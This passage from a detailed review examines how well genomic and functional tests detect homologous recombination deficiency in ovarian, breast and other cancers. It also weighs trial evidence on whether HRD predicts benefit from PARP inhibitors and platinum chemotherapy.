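Methylation data made a large difference in ovarian cancer. HRDetect classified 41 of the 66 ovarian tumors as having HRD. Of those 41, 20 had no known cause without methylation data, and 11 had none with it. For CHORD, the number fell from 14 of 34 to 5 of 34. Leaving out methylation data lowered HRDetect's AUROC in ovarian cancer from 0.987 to 0.828. The classifier's scores stayed the same, but the labels changed, so tumors with a methylated gene counted as mistakes.

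Next, the team replaced the usual cutoffs, 0.7 for HRDetect and 0.5 for CHORD, with separate cutoffs for each cancer type, chosen by cross-validation. The table shows how many positive results lacked a known cause before and after this change.

| Cancer type | New HRDetect cutoff | HRDetect: before → after | New CHORD cutoff | CHORD: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.68 | 11 of 87 → 11 of 88 | 0.10 | 7 of 76 → 9 of 84 |
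| Ovarian | 0.99 | 11 of 41 → 2 of 31 | 0.84 | 5 of 34 → 1 of 30 |
| Pancreatic | 0.98 | 20 of 71 → 9 of 59 | 0.13 | 5 of 46 → 5 of 54 |
| All three | | 42 of 199 (21%) → 22 of 178 (12%) | | 17 of 156 (11%) → 15 of 168 (9%) |

HRDetect still found about 96% of the tumors with a known cause, and CHORD's sensitivity rose from 85% to 94%. Štancl and colleagues estimate that unknown causes account for at most about 10% of HRD cases in this dataset. If they are right, a new classifier has few unexplained cases left to find in these three cancers.

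The methylation result strongly supports this view because it added new information about the tumors. The new cutoffs support it less strongly because the team chose them to separate tumors with a known cause from tumors without one. Such cutoffs tend to turn unexplained positives into negatives whether or not the tumors have HRD. Raising HRDetect's ovarian cutoff to 0.99, for example, reclassified nine unexplained tumors as HR-proficient without any new evidence about them. Some of the remaining cases may also have ordinary explanations, since the team had no methylation data for pancreatic cancer.

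The 10% figure provides little information about cancers in which HRD is rarer. Štancl and colleagues also had scores for 1,238 tumors of seven other types, but only five (four prostate cancers and one bile duct cancer) had biallelic BRCA loss and high scores from both classifiers. That was too few to set reliable cutoffs. The evidence is therefore weakest for the cancers in which NUS reports HRD-Fuse's greatest advantage. The figure also covers only tumors that HRDetect or CHORD can detect, so it omits any HRD tumors with scars that neither tool recognizes.

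### The RAD51 foci test

Researchers can check whether a tumor's cells can carry out part of the repair, instead of relying on causes or scars. A laboratory attaches fluorescent antibodies to RAD51, so that its clusters on broken DNA appear under a microscope as bright dots called foci. A tumor whose cells form few foci probably has HRD.

Capoluongo, Pellegrino and colleagues (2022), in *Alternative academic approaches for testing homologous recombination deficiency in ovarian cancer*, tried the test on stored tissue from 100 patients in the Italian MITO16A/MaNGO-OV2 trial. They counted foci only in cells that contained geminin, a protein present during and after DNA copying. Other cells rarely use homologous recombination, so a lack of foci in them would not indicate a defect. The team also stained for γH2AX, which marks double-strand breaks, because even an HR-proficient cell forms few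 foci if its DNA is intact.

The RAD51 score is the percentage of geminin-positive cells with at least five RAD51 foci. A score of 10% or less counted as HRD. The laboratory rejected a sample if it had fewer than 40 geminin-positive cells or if fewer than 25% of those cells had γH2AX foci.

Many samples did not meet these requirements. One of the 100 contained no tumor cells. Of the other 99, 10 had too few geminin-positive cells and 20 had too little DNA damage, so 30% failed. Capoluongo and colleagues suspect that delays or differences in preserving the tissue caused some of the failures. The genomic tests in the same study, including myChoice, gave an HRD result for at least 94% of samples.

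Both the RAD51 test and myChoice gave results for 65 tumors:

| | myChoice: HRD | myChoice: HR-proficient |
|---|---|---|
| **RAD51: HRD** | 34 | 16 |
| **RAD51: HR-proficient** | 7 | 8 |

The tests agreed on 42 tumors, or 65%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance because both tests gave mostly positive results. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

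myChoice was positive for 63.1% of the tumors and the RAD51 test for 76.9%. If the results were unrelated, both would be positive in 48.5% of tumors and both negative in 8.5%, for a chance agreement of 57.0%. So κ = (0.646 − 0.570) ÷ (1 − 0.570) = 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.07 to 0.42, so the two tests may not have agreed more than chance at all.

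The 16 tumors that were positive only on the RAD51 test are hard to interpret. They could have a recent repair defect that has not yet caused much copy-number damage, or poor tissue quality could have hidden their foci. Patient outcomes were more closely linked to the myChoice result than to the RAD51 result. After adjustment for age, general health, cancer stage and the amount of tumor left after surgery, patients with a positive myChoice result had progression or died at about half the rate of other patients (hazard ratio 0.53). For the RAD51 test, the hazard ratio was 0.94, with a confidence interval from 0.50 to 1.76. However, fewer patients had a RAD51 result, and the interval is wide enough to include a substantial benefit.

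*Predictive biomarkers for the efficacy of PARP inhibitors in ovarian cancer* describes more encouraging evidence from a 2010 study of patients who had chemotherapy before breast cancer surgery. The median RAD51 score was 2.6% in tumors that disappeared completely and 44% in those that did not.

The test can also miss some tumors with HRD, because foci show only that RAD51 has reached the break, not that the cell completes the repair. Witz and colleagues note that foci can still form in some of these tumors, such as those with changes in ATM, a gene that helps cells respond to DNA damage.

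Laboratories also use different scoring rules. A Dutch version of the test, called RAD51-FFPE, requires only two foci per cell and uses a cutoff of 15% for triple-negative breast cancer. Suppose 12 of 100 geminin-positive cells have at least five foci and two more have two to four. The score is 12% under the Italian trial's rule, which is HR-proficient, but 14% under the Dutch rule, which is below the cutoff and therefore HRD.

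### Seven methods on the same tumors

In *Comprehensive comparison of homologous recombination deficiency predictors in early-stage triple-negative breast cancer*, Nacer, Veerla and colleagues (2026) applied seven methods to 235 tumors from southern Sweden. Surgeons had removed all the tumors before any drug treatment, so few are likely to have regained homologous recombination in response to a drug.

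HRDetect and CHORD used whole-genome data. The CN17 signature and scarHRD, a program that calculates the HRD score, used copy-number changes. The other three methods were RAD51-FFPE; TS228, a classifier that measures the activity of 228 genes; and DeepHRD, which analyzes microscope images. Each method found HRD in 50–70% of the tumors it could classify, and the four DNA-based methods all found it in close to 60%.

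Tests can find defects in similar numbers of tumors but classify individual tumors differently. Nacer and colleagues used HRDetect as the reference because it classified every tumor and had performed consistently in many earlier studies. They acknowledged that this choice favors tumors that resemble those with BRCA loss.

| Method | Agreement with HRDetect |
|---|---|
| CHORD | 94% |
| scarHRD | 82% (κ = 0.62) |
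| CN17 | 70% |
| TS228 | κ = 0.41 |
| RAD51-FFPE | κ = 0.32 |

DeepHRD generally had the weakest agreement with the other methods.

HRDetect and CHORD disagreed on 12 of the 188 tumors that both could classify. In every case, HRDetect found HRD and CHORD did not. None of the 12 had a known fault in BRCA1, BRCA2, PALB2 or RAD51C. They had fewer substitutions and small insertions and deletions than the tumors that both tools classified as having HRD, although the proportion of normal cells in the samples was similar. They could be mild cases of HRD or false positives from HRDetect.

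In all, HRDetect classified 139 tumors as having HRD, and 39 of them (28%) had no known fault in those four genes. Štancl and colleagues found a much lower share, 13%, for HRDetect in breast cancer, even though both studies had methylation data. Their share may have been unusually low because their breast cancers came from the collection in which Davies and colleagues had developed HRDetect. Štancl and colleagues also counted faults in a few more genes. The true share of unexplained cases may therefore depend heavily on the patients and on how thoroughly researchers look for a cause.

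Most of the other methods classified about two-thirds of these 39 tumors as having HRD. The rates ranged from 46% for TS228 to 81% for RAD51-FFPE. The RAD51 result seems to confirm that most of the 39 had a real defect, but the test also found HRD in many of the 96 tumors that HRDetect classified as HR-proficient. It classified only 40 of them as HR-proficient. Since 31 of the 235 tumors had no RAD51 result, the test must have found HRD in 38–58% of the HRDetect-negative tumors it could classify. The 81% rate among the 39 is still higher, so the RAD51 test supports HRDetect for the group as a whole, but it can't confirm the result for each tumor.

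#### Sample quality and data processing

Several disagreements had technical causes. Samples that were positive by HRDetect but negative by scarHRD tended to have a lower proportion of tumor cells (lower purity), and many contained large numbers of immune cells.

The effect of purity also depends on sequencing depth, the average number of times the sequencer reads each position. Suppose 30% of the cells in a sample are tumor cells, each with a mutation in one of its two copies of a gene. About 15% of the DNA at that position would carry the mutation. Four or five reads would show it at a depth of 30, but only about two would at a depth of 15, and those are hard to distinguish from sequencing errors.

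CHORD could not classify 47 of the 235 tumors (20%). These tumors had lower purity and fewer detected mutations than the rest. CHORD could not classify 36% of the tumors sequenced at a depth of about 15, compared with 13% of those sequenced at more than 30. The 47 included some with BRCA faults, so leaving them out makes CHORD look more useful than it would be for all patients.

Processing choices can change the results even when the sequencing data are identical. Before measuring CN17, a program divides the genome into segments, each with a constant copy number. CN17 indicated HRD in 18% of the tumors when all segments were included, and in 61% after Nacer and colleagues removed segments of 500 kilobases or less. Removing short segments also raised scarHRD's agreement with HRDetect from 82% to 87%.

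HRDetect also made at least one apparent error. It classified a tumor with BRCA1 methylation as HR-proficient because a mismatch repair defect had added so many other mutations. myChoice classified the same tumor as having HRD. Štancl and colleagues mention a similar pancreatic cancer, which had lost both BRCA2 and a mismatch repair gene and scored near zero on both HRDetect and CHORD.

#### When agreement is misleading

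Methods can agree because they detect something that often accompanies HRD. Most triple-negative breast cancers belong to the basal subtype, in which HRD is common. A classifier that only distinguished basal tumors from other tumors would therefore agree with HRDetect fairly often. This may explain part of TS228's performance, since its κ with HRDetect fell from 0.41 in all tumors to 0.24 in the 187 basal ones. Even the 0.41 overstates the agreement, because Nacer and colleagues chose TS228's cutoff partly to improve its agreement with HRDetect.

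CN17 and RAD51 foci can also both suggest a repair defect in tumors that HRDetect classifies as HR-proficient. Among these tumors, those with many extra copies of a cancer-driving gene, such as CCNE1, tended to have more CN17 and fewer RAD51 foci than the others. Overactive cancer genes can disrupt DNA copying, which may damage the genome without a fault in a BRCA gene. Either CN17 and the RAD51 test are detecting a repair problem that HRDetect misses, or both are responding to this other kind of damage.

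Patient outcomes did not show which method was best. Among 149 patients who had chemotherapy after surgery, all seven methods gave hazard ratios of around 0.5, so patients classified as having HRD had about half the rate of cancer recurrence, new cancer or death. But none of these patients received platinum or a PARP inhibitor after surgery. The methods may all identify fast-growing tumors that respond well to chemotherapy in general, whether or not they have HRD. Tumors that HRDetect classified as having HRD but RAD51-FFPE classified as HR-proficient had the lowest rate of distant spread, which slightly favors HRDetect, although the group was small.

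### Agreement between commercial tests

Companies and hospitals often evaluate a new HRD test by comparing it with myChoice, which *Concordance between Three Homologous Recombination Deficiency (HRD) Assays* calls the gold standard. In the most recent comparison, *Multicenter Evaluation of Decentralized Homologous Recombination Deficiency Testing* (Vargas-Parra, Sesé and colleagues, 2026), three Spanish hospitals ran a test from SOPHiA Genetics on the same 24 ovarian cancers. Their results matched earlier myChoice results in 95%, 90% and 89% of the 18 to 20 tumors compared at each hospital. The table combines these figures with results from other studies summarized in the same paper and by Witz and colleagues.

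| Test | Agreement with myChoice | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OncoScan | 78–83% | Vargas-Parra and colleagues |
| AmoyDx HRD Focus Panel | 88% | Witz and colleagues |
| SOPHiA DDM HRD Solution | 89–95% | Vargas-Parra and colleagues |
| Oncomine Comprehensive Assay Plus | 91% | Vargas-Parra and colleagues |
| shallowHRDv2 | 91% | Witz and colleagues |
| TruSight Oncology 500 HRD | More than 93% | Witz and colleagues |
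| SeqOne HRD Solution | 95% | Witz and colleagues |

Many disagreements involve scores near a cutoff. One tumor in the Spanish study scored between −0.7 and 1.5 at the three hospitals, so it was positive at some and negative at others. Another tumor's results may have differed because the earlier laboratory tested a biopsy and the hospitals tested tissue removed during surgery.

Overall agreement between tests can also hide errors in one direction. *A Benchmark of In-House Homologous Recombination Repair Deficiency Testing Solutions* (Guarischi-Sousa, Kroll and colleagues, 2023) found that myChoice confirmed 91% of SOPHiA's positive results. It confirmed only 75% of AmoyDx's positive results but all of its negative ones. The extra AmoyDx positives are errors only if myChoice is correct.

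High agreement with myChoice is good evidence that a test can replace it, but weaker evidence that either test is right. Most of these tests measure the same large copy-number changes as myChoice, and several use the same three measures. As a result, they will tend to miss the same HRD tumors as myChoice and misclassify the same HR-proficient ones.

Tests also agree less when their developers do not choose the comparison. A project led by Friends of Cancer Research compared 13 tests on samples from the same 90 ovarian cancers. *Evaluative Methodology for HRD Testing* reports that the share of positive results ranged from 23% to 74%, depending on the test. The tests agreed more often on positive results in tumors with a BRCA mutation, according to MedPage Today's *Hillary Andrews on the Need to Standardize HRD Assays in Ovarian Cancer*.

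Witjes, de Hullu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of homologous recombination testing in ovarian carcinoma*, also found that results agreed less often for tumors with no known cause of HRD. Eight Dutch laboratories tested ten tumors. When a tumor had a known cause, 38 of 39 results (97%) agreed with the majority, compared with 33 of 38 (87%) when it didn't. Doctors most need an HRD test for tumors without a known cause, because a BRCA test can't resolve them.

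In routine use, the Dutch laboratories found HRD in 37% of high-grade serous ovarian cancers with the TruSight test, 60% with an exome-based test and 70% with a test based on shallow whole-genome sequencing, which reads the genome at very low depth. The laboratories tested different patients, but the gap is so large that differences between the tests probably contributed too.

### Reference materials

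A laboratory can check its measurements more directly by testing DNA with known properties. Jia and colleagues made such reference materials from ten cancer cell lines: six from lung cancers, three from breast cancers and one from a melanoma. Each line was matched with normal cells from the same patient. They mixed the cancer and normal DNA in seven proportions, from 0% to 100% cancer DNA, to imitate samples of different purity.

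Six groups each used their own software to analyze exome data from the mixtures. The team discarded unreliable results and kept copy-number changes that more than one analysis had found. The resulting HRD scores ranged from 11 to 96. Only three cell lines scored above the usual cutoff of 42, and all three came from breast cancers and had BRCA faults.

Whole-genome sequencing gave almost the same scores on average, but individual results could differ from the reference by more than 20 points. When four companies tested the materials with their own gene panels, one panel's scores averaged 12 points below the reference and another's averaged 8 points above. A 12-point underestimate would change the result for a tumor with a true score of 50 from positive to negative.

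The panel with the high scores used Myriad's myChoice assay. Most of the difference came from two cell lines that were clearly positive anyway. Even so, the reference scores are a consensus among programs, so a disagreement with myChoice does not show which is wrong. A laboratory can use these materials to check whether it measures copy-number damage consistently, but not whether a score of 42 means that homologous recombination has failed.

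### Evidence that can break the circle

To find out whether a positive result is real, researchers need evidence that did not contribute to the classifier, its labels or its cutoff, such as a cause of the defect that they discover only afterwards. Witjes and colleagues tested the BRCA1, BRCA2 and RAD51C promoters in ovarian cancers that had no harmful mutation in six repair genes. They found methylation in none of the 144 tumors that had tested negative for HRD and in 38 of the 100 that had tested positive, which leaves 62 positives unexplained. The HRD tests had measured only genomic damage, so they could not have used methylation to reach their results.

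The same approach could test HRD-Fuse. Suppose that it alone classified 50 tumors as having HRD. Researchers could look for biallelic loss or methylation of repair genes in those tumors and in 50 similar ones that every test had classified as HR-proficient. If they found such a cause in 15 of the first group and one of the second, HRD-Fuse would almost certainly have detected some real cases. The other 35 tumors in the first group would still be uncertain.

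Genetic evidence also needs checking. One laboratory in the MITO16A study reported BRCA mutations in 25 of 58 tumors where myChoice had found none, and missed nine of 28 mutations that myChoice had found. The team blamed the laboratory's method and software and decided to replace them.

A functional test such as RAD51 foci could help with tumors that have no known cause of a repair defect. *Functional biomarkers complementing static BRCA/HRD testing for dynamic PARP inhibitor therapy* explains that foci measure current repair, while scars are a historical record. The two kinds of test can therefore disagree about a tumor that has regained homologous recombination, even if both are right. Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by comparing the tests on untreated tumors, using tissue collected at the same time.

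Treatment outcomes come closest to what doctors and patients need to know. Vargas-Parra and colleagues consider response to targeted treatment the best way to validate an HRD test. But a tumor with HRD can resist PARP inhibitors for other reasons, and one without it can respond. In *Phospho-RPA2 predicts response to platinum and PARP inhibitors*, 47 of 63 patients who had received PARP inhibitors for ovarian cancer had many RAD51 foci, which suggests working repair. Among 25 of them who took the drugs after their first course of chemotherapy, those with many foci of another repair protein, RPA2, seemed to go longer before their cancer progressed. The difference was not statistically significant, but it suggests that a test based on RAD51 foci may miss some patients who benefit.

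Outcome studies also need a comparison group. In Nacer and colleagues' study, patients with HRD did better than other patients even without platinum or PARP inhibitors, so a good outcome after one of these drugs does not prove that the drug exploited a repair defect. Researchers would have to show that the drug helped patients with HRD more than it helped others.

Such evidence is especially scarce for tumors on which tests disagree. In the Friends of Cancer Research project, among ovarian cancers without BRCA mutations, those that most tests classified as having HRD had better outcomes on platinum than those without HRD, though MedPage Today notes that the group was small. This supports the tests where they agree, but it does not show whether a tumor that only one test classifies as having HRD would respond the same way.

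## Do patients whose tumors have the defect respond better to treatment?

In two large ovarian cancer trials, patients with HRD lived longer than other patients even in the placebo groups. A marker is prognostic if it separates patients who do well from those who do badly regardless of treatment, and predictive if it identifies patients who benefit more than others from a particular drug.

### Telling prognosis from prediction

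Telling the two apart requires comparing four groups: treated and untreated patients with the marker, and treated and untreated patients without it. The table uses made-up numbers to show the share of patients in each group who are alive after five years.

| | With the drug | Without the drug | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker A positive | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Marker A negative | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
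| Marker B positive | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Marker B negative | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

Marker A is purely prognostic, since the drug adds 10 points in both groups, while marker B is purely predictive. If every patient in a study took the drug, the researchers would see only the first column, where marker A separates the patients by 30 points and marker B by 20. Marker A would look like the better way to choose who gets the drug, although it is useless for that.

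PAOLA-1, a trial of the PARP inhibitor olaparib, has all four groups. Ray-Coquard, Leary and colleagues (2023), in *Olaparib plus bevacizumab first-line maintenance in ovarian cancer*, report these five-year survival rates, with HRD defined by myChoice:

| | With olaparib | With placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRD | 65.5% | 48.4% | +17.1 points |
| HR-proficient | 25.7% | 32.3% | −6.6 points |

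Patients with HRD did better on placebo than HR-proficient patients, so HRD was prognostic here. It also appears to have been predictive, because only patients with HRD seemed to benefit from olaparib.

### Three ovarian cancer trials

SOLO-1, PAOLA-1 and PRIMA tested PARP inhibitors as maintenance treatment, which patients take after chemotherapy to delay the cancer's return. All three trials enrolled patients with newly diagnosed advanced ovarian cancer who had done well on platinum chemotherapy. Two-thirds, chosen at random, got a PARP inhibitor and the rest got a placebo. In PAOLA-1, everyone also took bevacizumab, which blocks the growth of new blood vessels.

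In the table, a hazard ratio below 1 favors the drug, and 1 means no difference. The progression figures for PAOLA-1 come from its first analysis, and the other figures come from later analyses.

| Trial and drug | Group | Patients | Hazard ratio for progression or death | Hazard ratio for death (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLO-1, olaparib | BRCA mutation | 391 | 0.33 | 0.55 (0.40–0.76) |
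| PAOLA-1, olaparib | BRCA mutation | 237 | 0.31 | 0.60 (0.39–0.93) |
| PAOLA-1, olaparib | HRD without a BRCA mutation | 152 | 0.43 | 0.71 (0.45–1.13) |
| PAOLA-1, olaparib | HR-proficient | 277 | No benefit | 1.19 (0.88–1.63) |
| PRIMA, niraparib | HRD, with or without a BRCA mutation | 373 | 0.51 | 0.95 (0.70–1.29) |
| PRIMA, niraparib | HR-proficient | 249 | 0.67 | 0.93 (0.69–1.26) |

#### SOLO-1

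SOLO-1 had the most impressive survival results. DiSilvestro, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found in *Overall Survival With Maintenance Olaparib at a 7-Year Follow-Up* that 67.0% of the olaparib group were alive after seven years, compared with 46.5% of the placebo group. In the olaparib group, 45.3% were alive and had needed no further cancer treatment, compared with 20.6% on placebo, even though most of those given olaparib had taken it for no more than two years.

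The survival difference did not meet the trial's threshold for statistical significance. The p-value was 0.0004, but the plan required less than 0.0001 at this stage, to preserve statistical power for a final analysis once about 60% of the patients have died. By the seven-year analysis, 38% had died. Because the threshold was set so strictly to protect the final analysis, missing it gives little reason to doubt the benefit. A larger limitation for HRD testing is that every patient in SOLO-1 had a BRCA mutation, so the trial could not show whether patients without one would have gained less.

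#### PAOLA-1

PAOLA-1 enrolled 806 patients regardless of BRCA or HRD status, and 142 of them had no usable HRD result. Across the whole trial, olaparib did not significantly lengthen survival (a median of 56.5 months with olaparib and 51.6 without it). Ray-Coquard and colleagues planned the analyses by HRD status in advance but treated them as exploratory and did not formally test them for significance.

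A simple check of whether HRD was predictive is to divide the hazard ratio for death in patients with HRD by the hazard ratio in HR-proficient patients. The result would be close to 1 if HRD made no difference to the drug's effect. In PAOLA-1, it is 0.62 ÷ 1.19 = 0.52 (approximate 95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.81), which is fairly strong evidence that HRD is a predictive marker.

The evidence is weaker for patients with HRD but no BRCA mutation, whom a BRCA test misses. Olaparib clearly delayed progression in this group, but the confidence interval for survival includes the possibility of no benefit.

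ESMO's trial summary, *Olaparib plus bevacizumab provides clinically meaningful OS improvement*, cites the lack of benefit in HR-proficient patients as a reason to refine HRD tests so that they detect every case. This doesn't quite follow, because if many of these patients had undetected HRD, olaparib should have helped the group at least a little. If a quarter of them had HRD and benefited as much as the patients who tested positive, while the drug did nothing for the rest, the group's hazard ratio would be about 0.89, just inside the confidence interval. The trial is therefore compatible with a sizable minority of missed cases but provides no evidence of them.

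A false positive can also harm patients by exposing them to a drug's side effects. In SOLO-1, 21.2% of patients on olaparib had serious adverse events, most often anemia, compared with 13.8% on placebo.

#### PRIMA

Monk, Barretina-Ginesta and colleagues, in *Niraparib first-line maintenance therapy in patients with newly diagnosed advanced ovarian cancer*, report on the PRIMA trial, which followed 733 patients at high risk of recurrence for a median of about six years. Niraparib delayed progression but did not lengthen survival, either overall or in patients with HRD. Among patients with HRD, 35% of those who took niraparib were alive without progression after five years, against 16% of those on placebo. Overall survival at five years in these patients was 55% with niraparib and 56% with placebo.

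HRD was a strong prognostic marker in PRIMA, but it did not predict a survival benefit from niraparib. *Therapeutic landscape of ovarian cancer* gives median survival for patients with HRD as 71.9 months on niraparib and 69.8 on placebo, and for HR-proficient patients as 36.6 and 32.2. Dividing the hazard ratios as before gives 1.02 (roughly 0.67 to 1.57) for survival and 0.76 (0.52 to 1.12) for progression. The progression result hints at a larger effect in HRD but could be due to chance.

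One possible reason for the missing survival benefit is that many patients in the placebo group took a PARP inhibitor after their cancer progressed. This would narrow the difference between the groups even if the drug works. Among patients with BRCA mutations, 57.7% of those who started on placebo later took a PARP inhibitor. Monk and colleagues tried to correct for this in the BRCA group with three statistical methods, which lowered the hazard ratio for death from 0.94 to between 0.77 and 0.89, but all three confidence intervals still included 1.

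Later treatment does not explain well why PRIMA differed from the other two trials, because similar shares of placebo patients went on to take a PARP inhibitor in all three. Among patients with HRD who started on placebo, 48.4% later took one in PRIMA and 50.8% did in PAOLA-1. In SOLO-1, 44.3% did. PRIMA's result could have differed because the trials used different drugs, because they enrolled patients at different levels of risk, or because only PAOLA-1 added bevacizumab.

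Results in relapsed cancer resemble PRIMA's. *Personalized Systemic Therapies in Hereditary Cancer Syndromes* describes NOVA, a trial of niraparib in patients who had received at least two courses of platinum chemotherapy. In the HRD-positive subgroup, niraparib extended the median time to progression from 3.8 to 12.9 months, but median survival was 37.3 months with niraparib and 41.4 with placebo. HRD therefore predicts how long a PARP inhibitor will delay progression better than it predicts how long the patient will live.

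### Breast, prostate and pancreatic cancer

The large breast cancer trials selected patients by inherited BRCA mutations, not by HRD scores. In OlympiA, patients with high-risk early breast cancer took olaparib or a placebo for a year. According to Walmsley and colleagues, 89.8% of the olaparib group and 86.4% of the placebo group were alive after four years (hazard ratio 0.68).

In advanced breast cancer, PARP inhibitors delayed progression by about three months but did not clearly extend survival. *PARP inhibition with olaparib and talazoparib for HER2-negative advanced breast cancer* gives the results of two trials that compared them with chemotherapy:

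| Trial | Drug | Median time to progression or death | Hazard ratio for death |
|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiAD | Olaparib | 7.0 months, against 4.2 | 0.90 (0.66–1.23) |
| EMBRACA | Talazoparib | 8.6 months, against 5.6 | 0.85 (0.67–1.07) |

For patients without an inherited BRCA mutation, the evidence comes from small studies with no comparison group. These studies can show whether tumors shrink, which advanced cancers rarely do without treatment, but they can't measure a survival benefit. In the Olaparib Expanded trial, tumors shrank substantially in 9 of 11 patients with inherited PALB2 mutations. Among patients whose BRCA mutation had arisen in the tumor, half of the first group responded, but only 11 of 30 did when the researchers enrolled more. None of the 10 patients with CHEK2 mutations or the 11 with ATM mutations responded.

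This ranking fits the genomic evidence, since PALB2 loss leaves the genomic scars of HRD and CHEK2 loss does not. *A phase II study of talazoparib monotherapy* supports the link between these scars and response more directly. In patients with intact BRCA genes and mutations in other repair genes, the share of mutations from a signature resembling SBS3 correlated strongly with tumor shrinkage (r = 0.78). The correlation was still 0.74 without the patients who had PALB2 mutations, so these patients alone did not account for it.

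Promoter methylation has predicted response poorly so far. In the COMETA-Breast trial, 11 patients with advanced triple-negative breast cancer and BRCA promoter methylation received olaparib. Only one responded, and the median time to progression was two months. In another small study, a patient whose BRCA1 promoter was more than 80% methylated had a complete response. These results are consistent with only full methylation disabling the gene, but there are too few patients to be sure.

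Witz and colleagues describe BRCA mutations as the approved basis for choosing patients for PARP inhibitors in prostate and pancreatic cancer. Evidence from patients with these mutations does not show that patients with genomic scars and intact BRCA genes would benefit as much. There is even less evidence for this second group in cancers where HRD is rare.

### Platinum chemotherapy

The TNT trial compared carboplatin, a platinum drug that damages DNA, with docetaxel, which interferes with cell division, as the first treatment for metastatic triple-negative breast cancer. Among the 43 patients with inherited BRCA mutations, more tumors shrank with carboplatin than with docetaxel, and the cancer took longer to progress. Carboplatin had no such advantage in patients without a BRCA mutation. An inherited BRCA mutation therefore predicted benefit from platinum, although this result rests on only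 43 patients split between two drugs.

Whether genomic scars predict response is less clear. Several research groups gave patients with early triple-negative breast cancer platinum chemotherapy before surgery and found that tumors with high HRD scores were more likely to disappear completely. Walmsley and colleagues note that this held in patients without BRCA mutations. But *Identifying Biomarkers to Pair with Targeting Treatments within Triple Negative Breast Cancer* reports a similar association in patients who received anthracyclines or taxanes, and similar results in advanced disease. It concludes that the HRD score is prognostic in this cancer and does not predict response to a particular treatment.

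That conclusion may be slightly too strong. Anthracyclines also break DNA, so HRD could make tumors more sensitive to them for much the same reason that it makes them more sensitive to platinum, but taxanes work mainly by blocking cell division. Either way, a high HRD score would not help a doctor choose platinum over an anthracycline.

Studies that used whole-genome sequencing are smaller. *Expanding the Use of PARP Inhibitors as Monotherapy and in Combination* reports that HRDetect results were linked to survival in 33 patients with advanced breast cancer who had received platinum (p = 0.04). With so few patients, one or two different outcomes could have pushed the p-value above the usual threshold of 0.05. HRDetect results were also linked to outcomes in patients who had received chemotherapy more generally, with a hazard ratio of 0.42 for recurrence or death. The platinum result may therefore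 at least partly reflect prognosis rather than a specific response to platinum. The same could be true of HRD-Fuse's reported success with platinum, since NUS has not reported how well the model predicts outcomes on other drugs.

### Choosing patients for PARP inhibitors by their signatures

*Homologous recombination DNA repair deficiency and PARP inhibition activity* (Chopra, Tovey and colleagues, 2020) reports the RIO trial, which tested whether HRDetect identifies tumors that respond to a PARP inhibitor. In the trial, 43 patients with untreated breast cancer, almost all triple-negative, took rucaparib for two weeks before surgery or chemotherapy. They had biopsies and blood samples taken before and after the course of rucaparib.

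The main measure was Ki67, a protein found in dividing cells. A drop of at least half counted as a sign that the drug was working. Only 3 of 25 tumors (12%) had one, and the change in Ki67 was not related to HRD. Ki67 did not fall even in patients with inherited BRCA mutations, who were the most likely to respond. This suggests that Ki67 was a poor measure of the drug's effect over two weeks, but the trial still counts as negative on its main outcome.

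HRDetect did identify tumors with a plausible repair defect. It was positive in 18 of 26 triple-negative cancers and in one other breast cancer with a known BRCA2 mutation. Of these 19 tumors, 14 had a mutation or methylation that could explain a positive result, compared with none of the eight HRDetect-negative tumors. Tumors that formed few RAD51 foci after rucaparib also had higher HRDetect scores. Because rucaparib damages DNA, the second biopsy was a better test of whether cells could respond to damage than ordinary stored tissue would be.

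The evidence for a drug effect comes from circulating tumor DNA, fragments that tumors release into the blood. An early fall in these fragments is a sign that a treatment is working. The team measured the change in 19 patients, 15 of whom also had an HRDetect result. The level fell further in HRDetect-positive patients (p = 0.027) and in patients with inherited BRCA mutations (p = 0.021). Chopra and colleagues had planned this as an exploratory analysis. The result is encouraging for HRDetect, but it comes from only 15 patients after two weeks of treatment, with no placebo group and no information on whether the patients lived longer.

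Walmsley and colleagues also describe a retrospective study with more patients and longer follow-up. The researchers searched a database of medical records linked to tumor sequencing and found 177 patients with metastatic breast cancer who had taken PARP inhibitors. They classified the tumors with HRDsig, Foundation Medicine's copy-number classifier. The median time to progression was 6.3 months in patients with a positive result and 2.8 months in the others (hazard ratio 0.62, confidence interval 0.42 to 0.92). Median survival was 17.8 and 13.0 months, respectively, but that difference could be due to chance (hazard ratio 0.72, confidence interval 0.46 to 1.14).

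All 177 patients took the drug, so this study fills only the first column of the four-group table, and patients with HRD might also have gone longer without progression on chemotherapy. HRDsig was positive in 21% of the 28,920 patients with metastatic breast cancer in the database, whereas CHORD classified 12% of its metastatic breast cancers as having HRD. If some of HRDsig's extra positives are false, the true difference between patients with and without HRD could be larger than the study found.

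### When the scars outlast the defect

A tumor keeps its genomic scars even if it regains homologous recombination. Suppose a tumor without BRCA2 has 2,000 small insertions and deletions, of which 400 (20%) are microhomology deletions. A reversion mutation then restores BRCA2. As it grows, the tumor gains another 100 small insertions and deletions, of which only five are microhomology deletions. The proportion is now 405 of 2,100, or 19%. A classifier would give almost the same result as before, but the tumor could repair the damage from a PARP inhibitor.

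A tumor can also regain at least some repair ability by losing promoter methylation, losing the proteins that shield broken DNA ends, or making a BRCA protein that works only partially. Treatment favors all of these changes because, in a tumor of a billion cells, a few that can repair their DNA will survive a drug that kills the rest, and their descendants can then take over.

Walmsley and colleagues call reversion mutations the best-characterized form of resistance to PARP inhibitors, but do not estimate how common they are. They also cite the RADIOLA trial, which gave olaparib to patients with metastatic breast cancer and a mutation in BRCA1, BRCA2, PALB2, RAD51C or RAD51D. The trial measured RAD51 foci, which are a sign that a tumor can currently repair its DNA. Tumors shrank in 68.3% of the patients with few foci and in 21.4% of those with many. A gene test would not have distinguished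 these two groups. Some of the tumors with many foci may have regained the ability to repair DNA, while others may never have lost the second copy of the gene.

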